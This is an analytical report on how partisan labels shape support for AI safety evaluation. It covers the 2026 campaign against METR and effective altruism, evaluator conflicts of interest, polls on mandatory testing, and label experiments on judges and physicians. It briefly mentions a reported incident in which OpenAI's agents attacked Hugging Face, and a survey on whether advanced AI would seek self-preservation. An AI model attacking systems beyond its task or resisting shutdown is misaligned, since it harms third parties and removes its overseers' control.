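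Other critics say that safety rules serve large developers. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. In August 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", and Amodei responded in a statement covered in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

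The regulatory capture argument is strongest when a rule has a high fixed cost. A compulsory $2 million audit would take 0.02% of annual revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20% from one that earns $10 million. Exempting small developers would remove most of that disadvantage, so the strength of the argument depends on the terms of the rule. A sponsor's self-interest is also not enough to prove capture, since legislators of both parties backed public inspection of Idaho's risk software even though bail insurers stood to gain from slowing the software's spread.

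### The campaign against effective altruism and METR

In September 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) acquired a political label within a few days. METR is a non-profit outside evaluator that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic dangers. According to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, it began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, led by the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower AI development and naming METR as an example of the outside evaluators that developers should let in.

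The administration attacked effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety work. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that its under secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), Trump posted that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had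 warned about climate change. His post linked AI, a new subject, to one on which most Americans had already taken a side.

The administration also made a substantive argument that this view of safety would let China overtake the United States. People can assess that argument whatever they think of effective altruism. But Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described officials as casting effective altruists themselves as the enemy.

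Newspapers and activists extended the attack to METR. Also on 14 September, the Substack writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depended on money from Anthropic's success. Bass (2026) called the arrangement a "regulatory capture machine" and asked for a congressional investigation. The next day, the New York Post published *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), which described METR as a group of globalists who believed in open borders and genderless pronouns.

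On 16 September, The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeated the Post's claims that Christiano had been Amodei's housemate and OpenAI colleague, that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had been close to effective altruism at college, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford. The Blaze added that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two organisations linked to effective altruism and now works at Anthropic.

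On 21 September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*. The group compared safety evaluators to the researchers who had studied disinformation on social media, whom it called part of a "censorship industry". It also objected to Barnes's views on borders and to METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that receives more than half its money from the federal government.

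That week a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it. The adviser claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", named Amodei as one of the builders of its network, and called his family's ties "The Anthropic knot". Curi and Caputo also reported that people around the White House thought Anthropic employed too many "Biden-era liberals".

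Dario Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. But the personal ties to the movement were real, and *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, by a contributor to the movement's online forum, had listed many of them before the campaign began. Dario was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, popular in the movement, to give a share of income to effective charities, and he had lived in a group house with Karnofsky and Christiano.

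Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR answered critics by saying it takes no money from the leading AI developers. Critics had also pointed to its investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because one of the lead outside investigators is the spouse of Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended.

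Not everyone on the right backed the campaign, and some of it came from outside the right. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 16 September that House members from both parties had written to their leaders to ask for action on AI risks. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

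### Conflicts of interest and guilt by association

Some of these charges would matter regardless of politics, and outsiders can check them. An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it, or someone close to its staff, stands to gain or lose from the result. In its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports.

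Bass's argument about money centres on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz and his wife moved Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, and Bass claims that their foundation's wealth supports METR's funders. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the allegations, puts the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz replied that the shares belonged entirely to the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker associated with the foundation, said his organisation had not received the shares.

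Bass also wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", which goes well beyond this evidence. Xataka reports that METR accepts no donations from the AI companies it evaluates or from their employees. It also reports that METR raised $71 million in six months from donors that included the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts as well as groups close to effective altruism. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, writes that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. If that grant is part of the $71 million, it is about a seventh of the total. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that he cannot prove it.

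METR also accepts free use of the developers' models, which is worth a lot of money. This is partly a working condition rather than a payment, because METR needs access to a model to test it, but a developer could withdraw that access.

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre shared with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards that apply to accountants. METR's reply about Christiano addresses the dates of the appointment and the investigation, but a fuller answer would also give the date when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat.

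Gyges has two further objections that do not depend on anyone's motives. METR has about 35 employees, too few in his view to oversee a company with thousands, and Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had described its tests with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements for access.

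The same concerns apply beyond METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. Bak-Coleman found that staff moved among developers, charities and evaluators, and that many of the evaluators relied on money linked to effective altruism. He asks whether the public would trust an oil-industry watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked for developers are well placed to test models. Both points can be true, and the usual remedy is to have a second team without those ties repeat the most important tests.

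Barnes's views on borders, her colleagues' time at Oxford and the effective altruism movement's interest in shrimp have no bearing on whether METR scored a test correctly. Objections based on them are guilt by association. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of effective altruists leaned left, which helps explain why they are a convenient target for Republicans but is not evidence about their methods. The Blaze listed Oxford beside a shared house, which does bear on independence, so a reader who dismissed the Oxford link could easily miss the relevance of the house.

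Shared beliefs could still bias an evaluator, since staff who expect AI to end in catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger. Bass makes this charge too, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about money. An evaluator protecting its funders' shares in Anthropic might judge the company's models leniently, while an alarmist one would judge them harshly. A critic who said which error to expect could test for it by comparing METR's findings with an unrelated team's.

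### When renaming helps

Renaming a safety method works best when its political label comes from the words used to describe it. "AI safety" became associated with Biden, but an agency can drop the phrase and still run the same tests. In Idaho, a bill got more votes when it was framed around "transparency" instead of "bias", but it had also been weakened, so the votes are not clear evidence that new wording is enough.

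Critics apply labels such as "effective altruist" and "globalist" to the people who run a test. If METR renamed its evaluations, critics would still object to its staff and donors, but a different organisation might be able to run the same tests without being given the label. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top companies, and that the alternatives included businesses such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI for clients. An adopter who changed evaluators for that reason would keep the method but might lose some expertise.

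A method can also acquire the political label of its makers. Amodei named METR in the passage where he proposed embedded evaluators, and Foundation for Freedom Online then attacked the proposal and METR together. Critics would have found it harder to conflate the two if he had proposed several evaluators with different funders and politics.

The label "DMV for AI" applies to the method itself, because Sacks objects to a licensing office whatever its name and whoever runs it. Khlaaf and West's complaint about loose thresholds and the argument that fixed costs favour large companies are also objections to the method. Only changing the method could answer these critics, for example by exempting small developers or publishing a failure rate for each military use.

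## Whether a political label outweighs evidence

A political label can change which safety methods people adopt only if people weigh it alongside what they know about performance. Researchers can measure how much weight the label gets by showing people the same product under different labels. No published experiment seems to have done this with an AI safety test. The closest experiment used a chatbot, and an older one used light bulbs.

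### A chatbot with a partisan warning

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests whether ChatGPT is less persuasive to people who have just read that it favours the other party. The participants were 2,144 Americans, recruited online in December 2025 and January 2026, who roughly matched the population in age, sex and party.

Every participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated how strongly they held the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, then rated it again. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

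Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts. A third group read a mild partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. The fourth group read a stronger warning that added true statements about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and they saw a photograph of him with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump.

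| Message before the conversation | Average fall in the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Mild partisan warning | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| Strong partisan warning | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

In the control group, 34.4% of participants gave up their belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strong partisan warning. The general warning made no detectable difference.

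The partisan warnings weakened the arguments' effect but did not eliminate it. Participants who read the strong warning still changed their views about 72% as much as the control group. The warnings' effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and it was not significantly larger among strong partisans or people who disliked the other party.

Party loyalty probably explains at least part of the result. The warnings also gave participants a reason to doubt ChatGPT, because a careful person without any party loyalty might discount a chatbot's arguments after reading that its training data was skewed. But someone who was only correcting for a slant should sometimes have found ChatGPT more convincing. For example, a Republican who believes in rent control and reads that ChatGPT leans left should give extra weight to its argument against rent control, because that argument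 goes against its supposed bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the effect persisted whether or not the mistaken belief matched the position of the participant's party, although these comparisons used smaller groups.

The conversations also suggest how the warnings worked. The researchers had another language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of ignoring what ChatGPT told them. An official who distrusts an evaluator's politics may likewise question its report more closely rather than ignore it, which could be useful if the official questioned every report in the same way.

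Some of the outcomes measured were closer to adoption. The strong warning reduced participants' support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy by 0.24 standard deviations, and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again by 0.20. It also lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general by 0.10, although it was about only one company's product.

The experiment was about trust in a chatbot, not the adoption of a safety method. Its participants were members of the public who had one short conversation with one model and nothing at stake. Professionals such as physicians and judges may respond differently. ChatGPT had the same instructions in every group, so in the adoption model the result resembles c + d, the label's total effect on an effective method. To isolate the slope effect, the researchers would have needed to give other groups weak arguments and see whether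 the warning made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

### The same light bulb with and without an environmental label

Gromet, Kunreuther and Larrick (2013), in *Political Ideology Affects Energy-Efficiency Attitudes and Choices*, measured purchases rather than opinions. They gave participants a real choice of light bulbs, including an energy-efficient one that carried an environmental message for only some of them. When the efficient bulb was more expensive, conservative participants were less likely to buy it with the message than without. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy.

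In a survey by the same researchers, conservatives placed less value on reducing carbon emissions, which helps explain why the message did not attract them. But indifference to emissions is no reason to reject a bulb they would otherwise have bought, since it saved just as much electricity. The message seems to have put some conservatives off.

A political label could matter less to an agency buying an AI system than to a shopper buying a light bulb. The shopper chooses for one household and pays the extra cost personally, while the agency spends public money, must usually justify its choice, and may have lawyers and engineers to advise it. But a shopper can understand a claim about electricity bills fairly easily, whereas few officials can check a claim about a blocking classifier, so officials have more reason to rely on the label.

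### Experiments that change the evidence

Researchers can also keep the politics of a policy fixed and vary what they tell officials about its success. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden, Dynes and Shor, 2017) reports two experiments that did this in national surveys of American municipal officials. The officials read about other cities' zoning and home foreclosure policies, then could choose to learn more about them.

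Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Emphasising the policy's success overcame this reluctance, and so did telling them that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. Officials who would normally favour the policy were less willing to learn from communities run by the other party.

These results count against the strongest version of the claim that politics makes officials ignore evidence. However, the experiments measured officials' interest in a policy rather than whether they adopted it, and the cities that ran the nudge trials dropped most of the changes that worked. Evidence that a politically awkward method works may therefore make officials more interested in it without leading them to use it.

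Officials in the experiments were also told plainly that a policy had worked. Officials who deal with AI seldom get such a clear result, because benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often rank models differently. A sceptical official who hears that a fairness audit "succeeded" can reasonably ask by what measure. It is easier for that official to verify that their own party has adopted the audit. A test that a Republican-led state already requires might therefore interest Republican officials elsewhere more than another good benchmark score would.

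Officials of different parties may not see the same evidence. In *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) found that Democratic-controlled congressional committees and left-leaning think tanks cited more research than Republican-controlled committees and right-leaning think tanks, and that the two sides cited largely different papers.

Citations are an imperfect measure of how much evidence influences policy. A committee may choose a policy first and add supporting papers afterwards, so the party that cites more research does not necessarily follow it more closely. But if the partisan difference in citations extends to AI, a published result showing that a safety method works would reach one party's staff more often than the other's. Republican and Democratic officials could then disagree about the method even if both responded sensibly to the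 evidence they had seen.

### Party gaps among officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* measured support for two kinds of safety rule among 1,028 elected officials of counties, towns and cities. Of these officials, 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", and 52% supported audits of hiring software for bias. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, Republicans' agreement on a five-point scale was about 0.6 points lower than Democrats' for the safety rules and about 0.8 points lower for the audits. The gap for universal basic income, a more familiar partisan issue, was about 1.7 points.

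The gaps for safety rules and hiring audits are too similar to show that audits were more divisive. The question on safety rules also mentioned fairness, so its results cannot separate views on safety from views on fairness. Neither question named a sponsor, so the gaps may reflect different views of government rather than a reaction to labels.

General support for government regulation of AI rose between the two surveys, from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, in the year that included the release of ChatGPT. The officials surveyed were different each time, so some of the change could come from who took part. Both surveys came before Biden's executive order, so they cannot measure its effect.

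### Party gaps among the public

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 about what matters to them when they choose an AI service. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated measures against dangerous content 5.65 on average and efforts to reduce bias 5.54. Supporters of the Democrats in America and the Greens in Germany rated both as more important than other respondents did. The party difference over bias was larger in Germany than in America.

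The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey from June and July in which 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said it had done too much, while 12% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought the amount was about right. The parties therefore differed mainly over whether existing rules were enough, and Republicans may have been more satisfied partly because their party was in power.

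Larger gaps appear when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported that in an earlier survey, from February and March, 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. This 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight policy areas surveyed. The gaps for immigration, inflation and the economy were about ten points wider.

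Confidence in government regulation of AI can depend on which party is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the share of people with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Biden to Trump, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Policy also changed in that period, so some people may have been judging the government's actions instead of its party. But the result suggests that support for government testing could change with elections, even if the tests stayed the same.

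### Polls on mandatory testing

Polls in 2026 found that majorities of both parties favoured compulsory testing before a model's release. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported a poll of Republican voters shared in May by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for rules on AI. In that poll, 71% preferred mandatory independent security testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing. In a July survey of American adults by the polling firm Verasight, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky one.

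The most detailed figures come from the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls Americans on AI rules. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, reported that 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety tests before release. On some questions, age divided voters more than party did. For example, 50% of voters under 35 preferred mandatory government review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters.

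The exact questions, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), show that the party gap changed direction with the wording:

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
| A formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% |
| Required instead of voluntary government review | 70% | 62% |
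| A formal review like that for new drugs, instead of light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% |

Republicans were nine points more supportive than Democrats when the question described federal experts looking for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Democrats were twelve points more supportive than Republicans when the question compared the review to drug approval and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. The poll's stated margin of error implies that any gap between the parties could be off by roughly ten points, so neither gap is very reliable. However, the same people answered both questions, and the 21-point swing between them is large.

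The wording did not vary at random, so several explanations are possible. "National security" is a more Republican theme than consumer protection. The question about federal experts also described tests that a Republican administration was already arranging, which may have reassured Republicans. The format also changed, from supporting or opposing one proposal in the first three questions to choosing between two approaches in the last two.

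An organisation that wants stronger rules may choose questions that favour them. But the AI Policy Institute published its wording, and most of its questions on testing gave an argument from each side. Respondents did not learn which party made which argument. The poll did name the Republican senator and the Democratic senator who sponsored one bill, which would protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Support was 68% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans. The poll had no version that named only one of the senators, so we can't tell how either name affected support.

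### How leaders can politicise a popular method

Leaders can block a method that voters like without changing those voters' minds. The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2026 that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. A politician who opposes compulsory testing therefore risks fewer votes than the polls on testing suggest, because most people will choose a candidate for other reasons. That politician may also hope to please donors, or may sincerely think that tests would slow American companies down. The party's position can then move far from its voters' preferences.

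State AI laws and model testing are two examples. In the June poll by the AI Policy Institute, only 20% of Republican voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Yet Trump and some Republicans in Congress had already proposed a bill to do so, according to a question in a December poll by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress (2025). On 2 June 2026, eight days before the institute's poll began, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models for government review voluntarily, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported. Republican voters in the poll preferred required review to voluntary review by 62% to 24%.

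Leaders can also change what voters think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cites research on other polarised issues in which people tended to follow their party's leaders and rely less on the substance of the arguments. Few voters know how red teaming works, so a leader may be able to define it for them. A leader could describe a test for bioweapons as a plan to let officials decide which AI products people may use, and a voter who supports the test might reject the plan without noticing that they are the same thing. The shifting party gaps in the June poll are consistent with this, since they show that support depends on the description.

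Persuasion has limits, though. Mandatory tests have the support of 72% of Republicans, so leaders would have to change the minds of more than one in five Republican voters to make that support a minority view. In the ChatGPT experiment, the arguments kept most of their effect despite the strong warning. A leader's attack on a method can also make the other side more likely to support it. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so some of them might support a test because he opposed it.

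The reputations of AI companies give mixed evidence on how far voters follow political leaders. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and twelve points higher in 2026 (Washington Times, May 2026). But Anthropic's scores in the two parties differed by only one point, even though Trump and Hegseth had ordered federal agencies earlier that year to stop using its products. The public may have paid little attention to the order, or the poll may have been taken too soon afterwards to show an effect. The poll also came before the September campaign against Anthropic and effective altruism, so newer figures could look different.

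The Demand Progress poll shows why an ordinary poll that names a politician cannot establish how much the name changes people's views. Its question described the bill to bar state AI rules as backed by Trump and some Republicans, and 71% of Democrats said Democratic leaders should oppose it, while 14% said they should support it. The AI Policy Institute's June poll did not mention Trump in its question on state rules, and still only 16% of Democrats wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The questions and dates differ, but Democratic support may already have been so low that Trump's name could not reduce it much.

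### What a direct experiment would need

A randomised experiment could isolate the effect of a party's name on support for AI safety testing, but no published result seems to exist. In a registered trial, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) plans to ask 600 to 800 people to reflect on their economic identity, their cultural identity or neither. Participants then divide $100 among four organisations that address different consequences of AI, and say which policies they support. The trial does not vary who sponsors a safety test, so it would not isolate the effect of a party's name. It should run until 1 November 2026, and its registration contains no results.

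The trial may also be too small to detect an effect like the one in the ChatGPT experiment. Wang calculates that it can reliably detect differences between two groups as small as about 0.24 to 0.28 standard deviations, but the strong warning about ChatGPT changed beliefs by 0.22.

A direct test would vary both the sponsor and the evidence. Participants might read about a blocking classifier that misses either 5% or 40% of dangerous requests, then say whether a government agency should require it. The description would name either no sponsor or one from the party they oppose. Comparing support across the four versions would show whether the sponsor's name had a level effect, a slope effect or both. If support matched the invented adoption rates in the worked example, the experiment would need about 1,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the slope effect.

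An online panel could supply that many members of the public within days. Officials are much harder to recruit. The survey of local officials took two rounds to reach about a thousand people, and Jacobson and colleagues got replies from very few of the state legislators they contacted. Researchers could recruit fewer officials by asking each one to judge several methods under different sponsors, but officials who noticed the pattern might try harder to appear consistent than they would at work.

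## Whether professional training protects judgement

The chatbot and light-bulb experiments tested members of the public, but specialists usually decide how to test an AI system and how to interpret the results. Trained people may judge the methods of their own field by performance, whatever their politics. If so, a political label would affect voters and politicians more than the people who run the tests, who could keep using a method even where its formal adoption declined.

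Intelligence alone does not seem to protect judgement. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, cite several studies in which the people best at careful analytical reasoning were also the most politically divided over subjects such as climate change and gun control. They think training protects judgement through pattern recognition instead. A strong chess player quickly sees which positions are promising because thousands of hours of play have taught them what to look for. A lawyer similarly learns to notice the features of a case that matter in law and disregard the rest.

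Professional judgement depends on standards the profession shares and on practice with feedback, since people correct their first impressions by reviewing their successes and failures. Colleagues also help, because even lawyers who disagree about a ruling can usually tell whether the judge relied on legal grounds or on sympathy for one side.

### Judges and lawyers

Kahan and colleagues tested this idea on 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Each participant ruled on two invented cases in which the law was ambiguous. In one case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife reserve, and participants had to decide whether this broke a ban on depositing "junk" or "debris". Half the participants read that the defendants were helping migrants cross the border illegally, and half that they were construction workers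 building a border fence, although the defendants' identity was legally irrelevant.

The researchers also asked four questions about values. Members of the public who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility found a violation 77% of the time when the defendants were aid workers, but 41% of the time when they were building the fence. Those who favoured equality and collective responsibility found a violation 52% of the time for the aid workers and 74% for the fence builders. Among lawyers with the same two outlooks, all four figures were between 25% and 40%. The judges' rulings did not follow their values either. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

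The protection covered only legal questions. When the judges rated risks such as climate change and legal marijuana, they divided along cultural lines, as the public did.

The cases were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited most of the judges at conferences, so they may not represent all state judges. The experiment also measured whether professionals agreed, not whether they were right. In law the two are close, because the correct reading of an ambiguous statute is largely the one that competent judges would accept. But whether a drug or a safety test works does not depend on how many experts agree about it.

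### Physicians

Hersh and Goldenberg (2016), in *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues*, found that doctors' politics predicted some of their professional decisions. According to The Journalist's Resource, they used voter registration records to identify the party of more than 20,000 primary care doctors in 29 states. They surveyed 1,529 Democrats and Republicans without revealing that they knew each doctor's party, and used the answers of 233, or about 15%.

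The doctors read nine short descriptions of patients, then rated how serious each problem was and how likely they were to give particular advice. Republicans were more concerned about marijuana and abortion, and Democrats about guns in the home. The two groups differed only slightly over discussing the health risks of alcohol and cigarettes. These comparisons adjusted for the doctors' age, sex and religiosity. According to Infectious Disease News (2016), the researchers deliberately included many Democrats and Republicans from the same practices, in case doctors with different politics tended to see different kinds of patients.

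Some of these differences reflect values more than errors. Democratic doctors were more likely to advise parents not to keep guns at home, while Republican doctors were more likely to ask whether the guns were stored safely. Both are ways to prevent accidents, but they imply different views of gun ownership.

A study of Covid-19 is more troubling, because it asked about facts within the physicians' own specialty. Levin, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople*, analysed answers from 410 American critical care physicians and 882 laypeople. The physicians read about a severely ill patient and chose treatments. Conservative physicians were about five times as likely as liberal and moderate ones to say they would give hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had endorsed for Covid-19.

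Training seems to have reduced the political differences without removing them. For each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, physicians' beliefs shifted by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for laypeople. Much of this reduction came from agreement between liberal and moderate physicians. Conservative physicians were often as far from the moderates as conservative laypeople were.

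Levin and colleagues also ran an experiment that isolates the effect of a label. Participants read about a large randomised trial that found no evidence that a drug worked against Covid-19. Half were told the drug was ivermectin, which had become politically controversial, and half saw only the invented name "GL-22". Among physicians and laypeople combined, conservatives rated the trial as less informative, less rigorous and more likely to have biased authors when it named ivermectin. The result for physicians alone was inconclusive. Ivermectin may have been a poor choice for testing physicians, and hydroxychloroquine would have been a better one. UPMC (2023), the hospital group linked to the University of Pittsburgh, reported that conservative ideology was associated with favourable views of ivermectin among laypeople but not among physicians.

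### What could reconcile the results

The judges' profession had taught them to separate the question they were deciding from politics. They had to decide whether a water container is "debris", which doesn't depend on who left it there. The primary care doctors often faced questions that their profession had not taught them to separate in this way. For example, how seriously a doctor takes a patient's marijuana use depends partly on the doctor's own view of marijuana.

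In an older experiment by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, which Kahan and colleagues describe, judges and law students read research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics predicted whether they thought the research should settle the penalty's constitutionality, which also depends on moral views. Their politics did not predict whether they would admit the research as evidence, which is a more technical question. The law students' politics predicted both answers.

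This distinction cannot explain the Covid-19 results, because whether hydroxychloroquine helps patients is a factual question. The newness of the disease is probably not the full explanation either, since most of the data came from March and April 2022, two years into the pandemic. All the physicians were board-certified, so formal qualifications were not enough to protect their judgement.

Poor feedback is a more likely explanation. A doctor who gives a drug to a critically ill patient sees whether the patient survives, but not what would have happened without the drug. Judges, by contrast, publish their reasons, and appeal courts and other lawyers look for faults in them. Information from outside the profession probably mattered too. A preference for Fox News predicted eight of the outcomes that Levin and colleagues measured, and controlling for it reduced the estimated effect of ideology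 on those outcomes by an average of 28%. How physicians followed scientific research did not vary with their politics. None of these studies varied the quality of feedback, so its role is conjecture.

Professional agreement can also weaken over time. Stanford GSB's *Partisan Polarization Has Crept Into the Doctor’s Office* describes how Republican and Democratic physicians began to diverge in the mid-2000s in their use of aggressive treatments that offer little benefit. The parties were fighting over healthcare policy at the time, but the cause of the divergence is uncertain.

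### What AI researchers' views depend on

AI researchers disagree about more basic questions than whether a particular test works. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about 10% of the 1,090 who were emailed the survey. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were safety researchers.

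Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Those in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Those in the second expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

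Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was weak (-0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers). People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Field also gave each respondent a short text to read, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. None of the texts clearly changed their views.

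The survey does not report respondents' party or ideology, so it cannot show whether their politics influenced their views of AI. People interested in safety may also have been more likely to reply. Still, the respondents were less divided over safety work than over the danger. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and people in industry agreed least, although there were only about 18 of them. So a researcher who thinks talk of catastrophe is exaggerated may still be willing to use a safety method.

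Researchers get almost no feedback on their beliefs about catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and no record of similar events to learn from. Studies of the question therefore have to rely on opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a Delphi study with 272 international experts to prioritise AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts give their judgements over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The method can show where experts agree, but as with the judges, agreement does not establish that they are right.

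### How people enter safety evaluation

A doctor must take a degree, pass examinations, practise under supervision and obtain a licence. Safety evaluation has no equivalent path. Some people come from computer science or cybersecurity, and others through fellowships, which pay newcomers to do a research project with a mentor. Field's survey was itself a fellowship project, funded by the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, England. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers who replied had taken part in the same programme, so their answers may reflect that fellowship more than the profession.

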